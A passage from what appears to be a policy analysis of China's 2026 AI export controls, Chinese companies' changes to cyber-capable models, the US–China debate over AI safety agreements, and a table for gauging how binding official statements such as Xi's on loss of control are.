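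ChinaTalk notes that the public-domain exemption gives companies an incentive to release large models before the rule becomes final. The exemption would apply to a dangerous model just when its weights could no longer be recalled.

Officials and state media justified the package differently. The commerce ministry's spokesperson spoke of human control and of misuse by "non-state actors", according to The Straits Times. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) stressed national security and the need to keep core technologies from leaving the country.

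The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the measures are mainly about leverage. A top-ten ranking would cover almost any leading Chinese model, whether or not it was especially dangerous. The list also includes chip designs and methods for linking thousands of processors, which have little to do with misuse. Foreigners who can use a model only through a Chinese provider will remain dependent on that provider.

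This explanation is persuasive for most of the list, but not all of it. The proposed ban on exporting tools for automated attacks has a plain safety or security purpose, as does the ban in the biomedical part on techniques for genetically modifying pathogens to give them new functions. The ministries seem to have put a few real safety measures into a package that mostly protects valuable technology.

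On 22 October, six days after the announcement, an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration therefore does not seem to have been a serious obstacle for them.

In November Ding and Anderson reported that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent had removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights.

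The proposed ban may have prompted these changes, but the companies had other reasons too. The security firm CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, which was bad publicity for the whole industry. Z.AI had carried out its security reviews in August, before the ministries published anything. Graylin had heard in July that Alibaba kept some models closed for business reasons. If the draft contributed, companies changed their products to suit a rule they did not yet have to obey.

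### Openings for agreement, or no good faith?

MIRI cites statements from several levels of the state to argue that China has consistently shown a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Ambassador Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 against "reckless competition" between countries. In 2026, Xi Jinping asked for a global governance framework based on consensus.

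Chinese officials rarely depart from what their leaders have said, so Xi's words make it safer for them to discuss loss of control with foreigners. Other governments can also quote those words when they propose an agreement to Beijing. Graylin found some interest in going further. Several people he met at WAIC volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

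MIRI chose these quotations because they seemed promising, and it mixes statements by officials with those of scientists such as Zeng Yi, who cannot commit the government. The officials made most of their remarks to foreign audiences. China does not offer in any of these remarks to limit a particular kind of model or to let outsiders check that it has done so.

McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, expects Beijing to treat safety talks as a way to get American chips, as he says it did in Geneva in 2024. Before the May 2026 summit, he estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States. He argues that Beijing believes it can catch up, so it has an incentive to avoid an agreement with real limits, which would make that harder.

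McGuire also thinks history makes China a poor partner for arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their own advantages, and believe that concessions weakened the Soviet Union. Washington and Moscow signed their first crisis agreements within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, but China has had no comparable scare. McGuire argues that even if China accepted limits on AI, nobody could verify that it was keeping them.

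He proposes tightening export controls until the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months. China might then want an agreement because it would fear American AI more than it valued its own freedom to develop AI. This depends on Chinese leaders giving up hope of catching up. Pressure could equally convince them to build their own chips and models faster, and Chinese companies have narrowed the gap since he wrote.

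The September 2026 agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents fits both accounts. China was willing to talk, as MIRI would expect, but it accepted no limit on its models, as McGuire would expect. An agreement that restricted a valuable Chinese model and allowed some outside checking would be much stronger evidence of good faith.

The two sides are closer on misuse. McGuire accepts that both countries have an interest in keeping biological weapons from terrorists. Graylin likewise thinks proposals about cyber, biological and chemical misuse have a better chance with Chinese regulators than proposals about loss of control. He agrees with the sceptics that Beijing concedes little in its offers, but thinks some are worth accepting if they give each country a new way to check on the other. The Chinese participants he met, in turn, doubted whether the United States would honour an agreement.

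### How to read a new statement

Readers can quickly estimate how much force a new official statement has by asking six questions. The table applies them to the sentence in Xi's July 2026 speech that most directly addresses the danger. In it, he said that "we must" keep up with AI's rapid progress and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

| Question | What to look for | Xi's sentence |
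|---|---|---|
| Who issued it? | Rank, and power over the subject | The head of the Party and the state |
| What type of text is it? | Its place in the legal or Party ranking | A speech to an international conference, with political but no legal force |
| What is the verb? | "Prohibit" or "establish" asks for more than "explore" or "improve" | "Refine", which assumes that measures already exist |
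| Which body has to act? | A named ministry or agency | None; "we" could mean China or all countries |
| Is there a deadline? | A date for a draft, a report or compliance | None; "constantly" implies continuing work |
| What happens if nobody acts? | A fine, a refused licence or a poor assessment | Nothing specified |

The sentence comes from the most powerful issuer possible but has almost nothing else that would make it binding. A Chinese official can cite it to justify work on loss of control, but cannot easily be punished for failing to do that work. The same wording would matter much more in a CAC rule that named a testing body, set a date and allowed the agency to stop a model's release.
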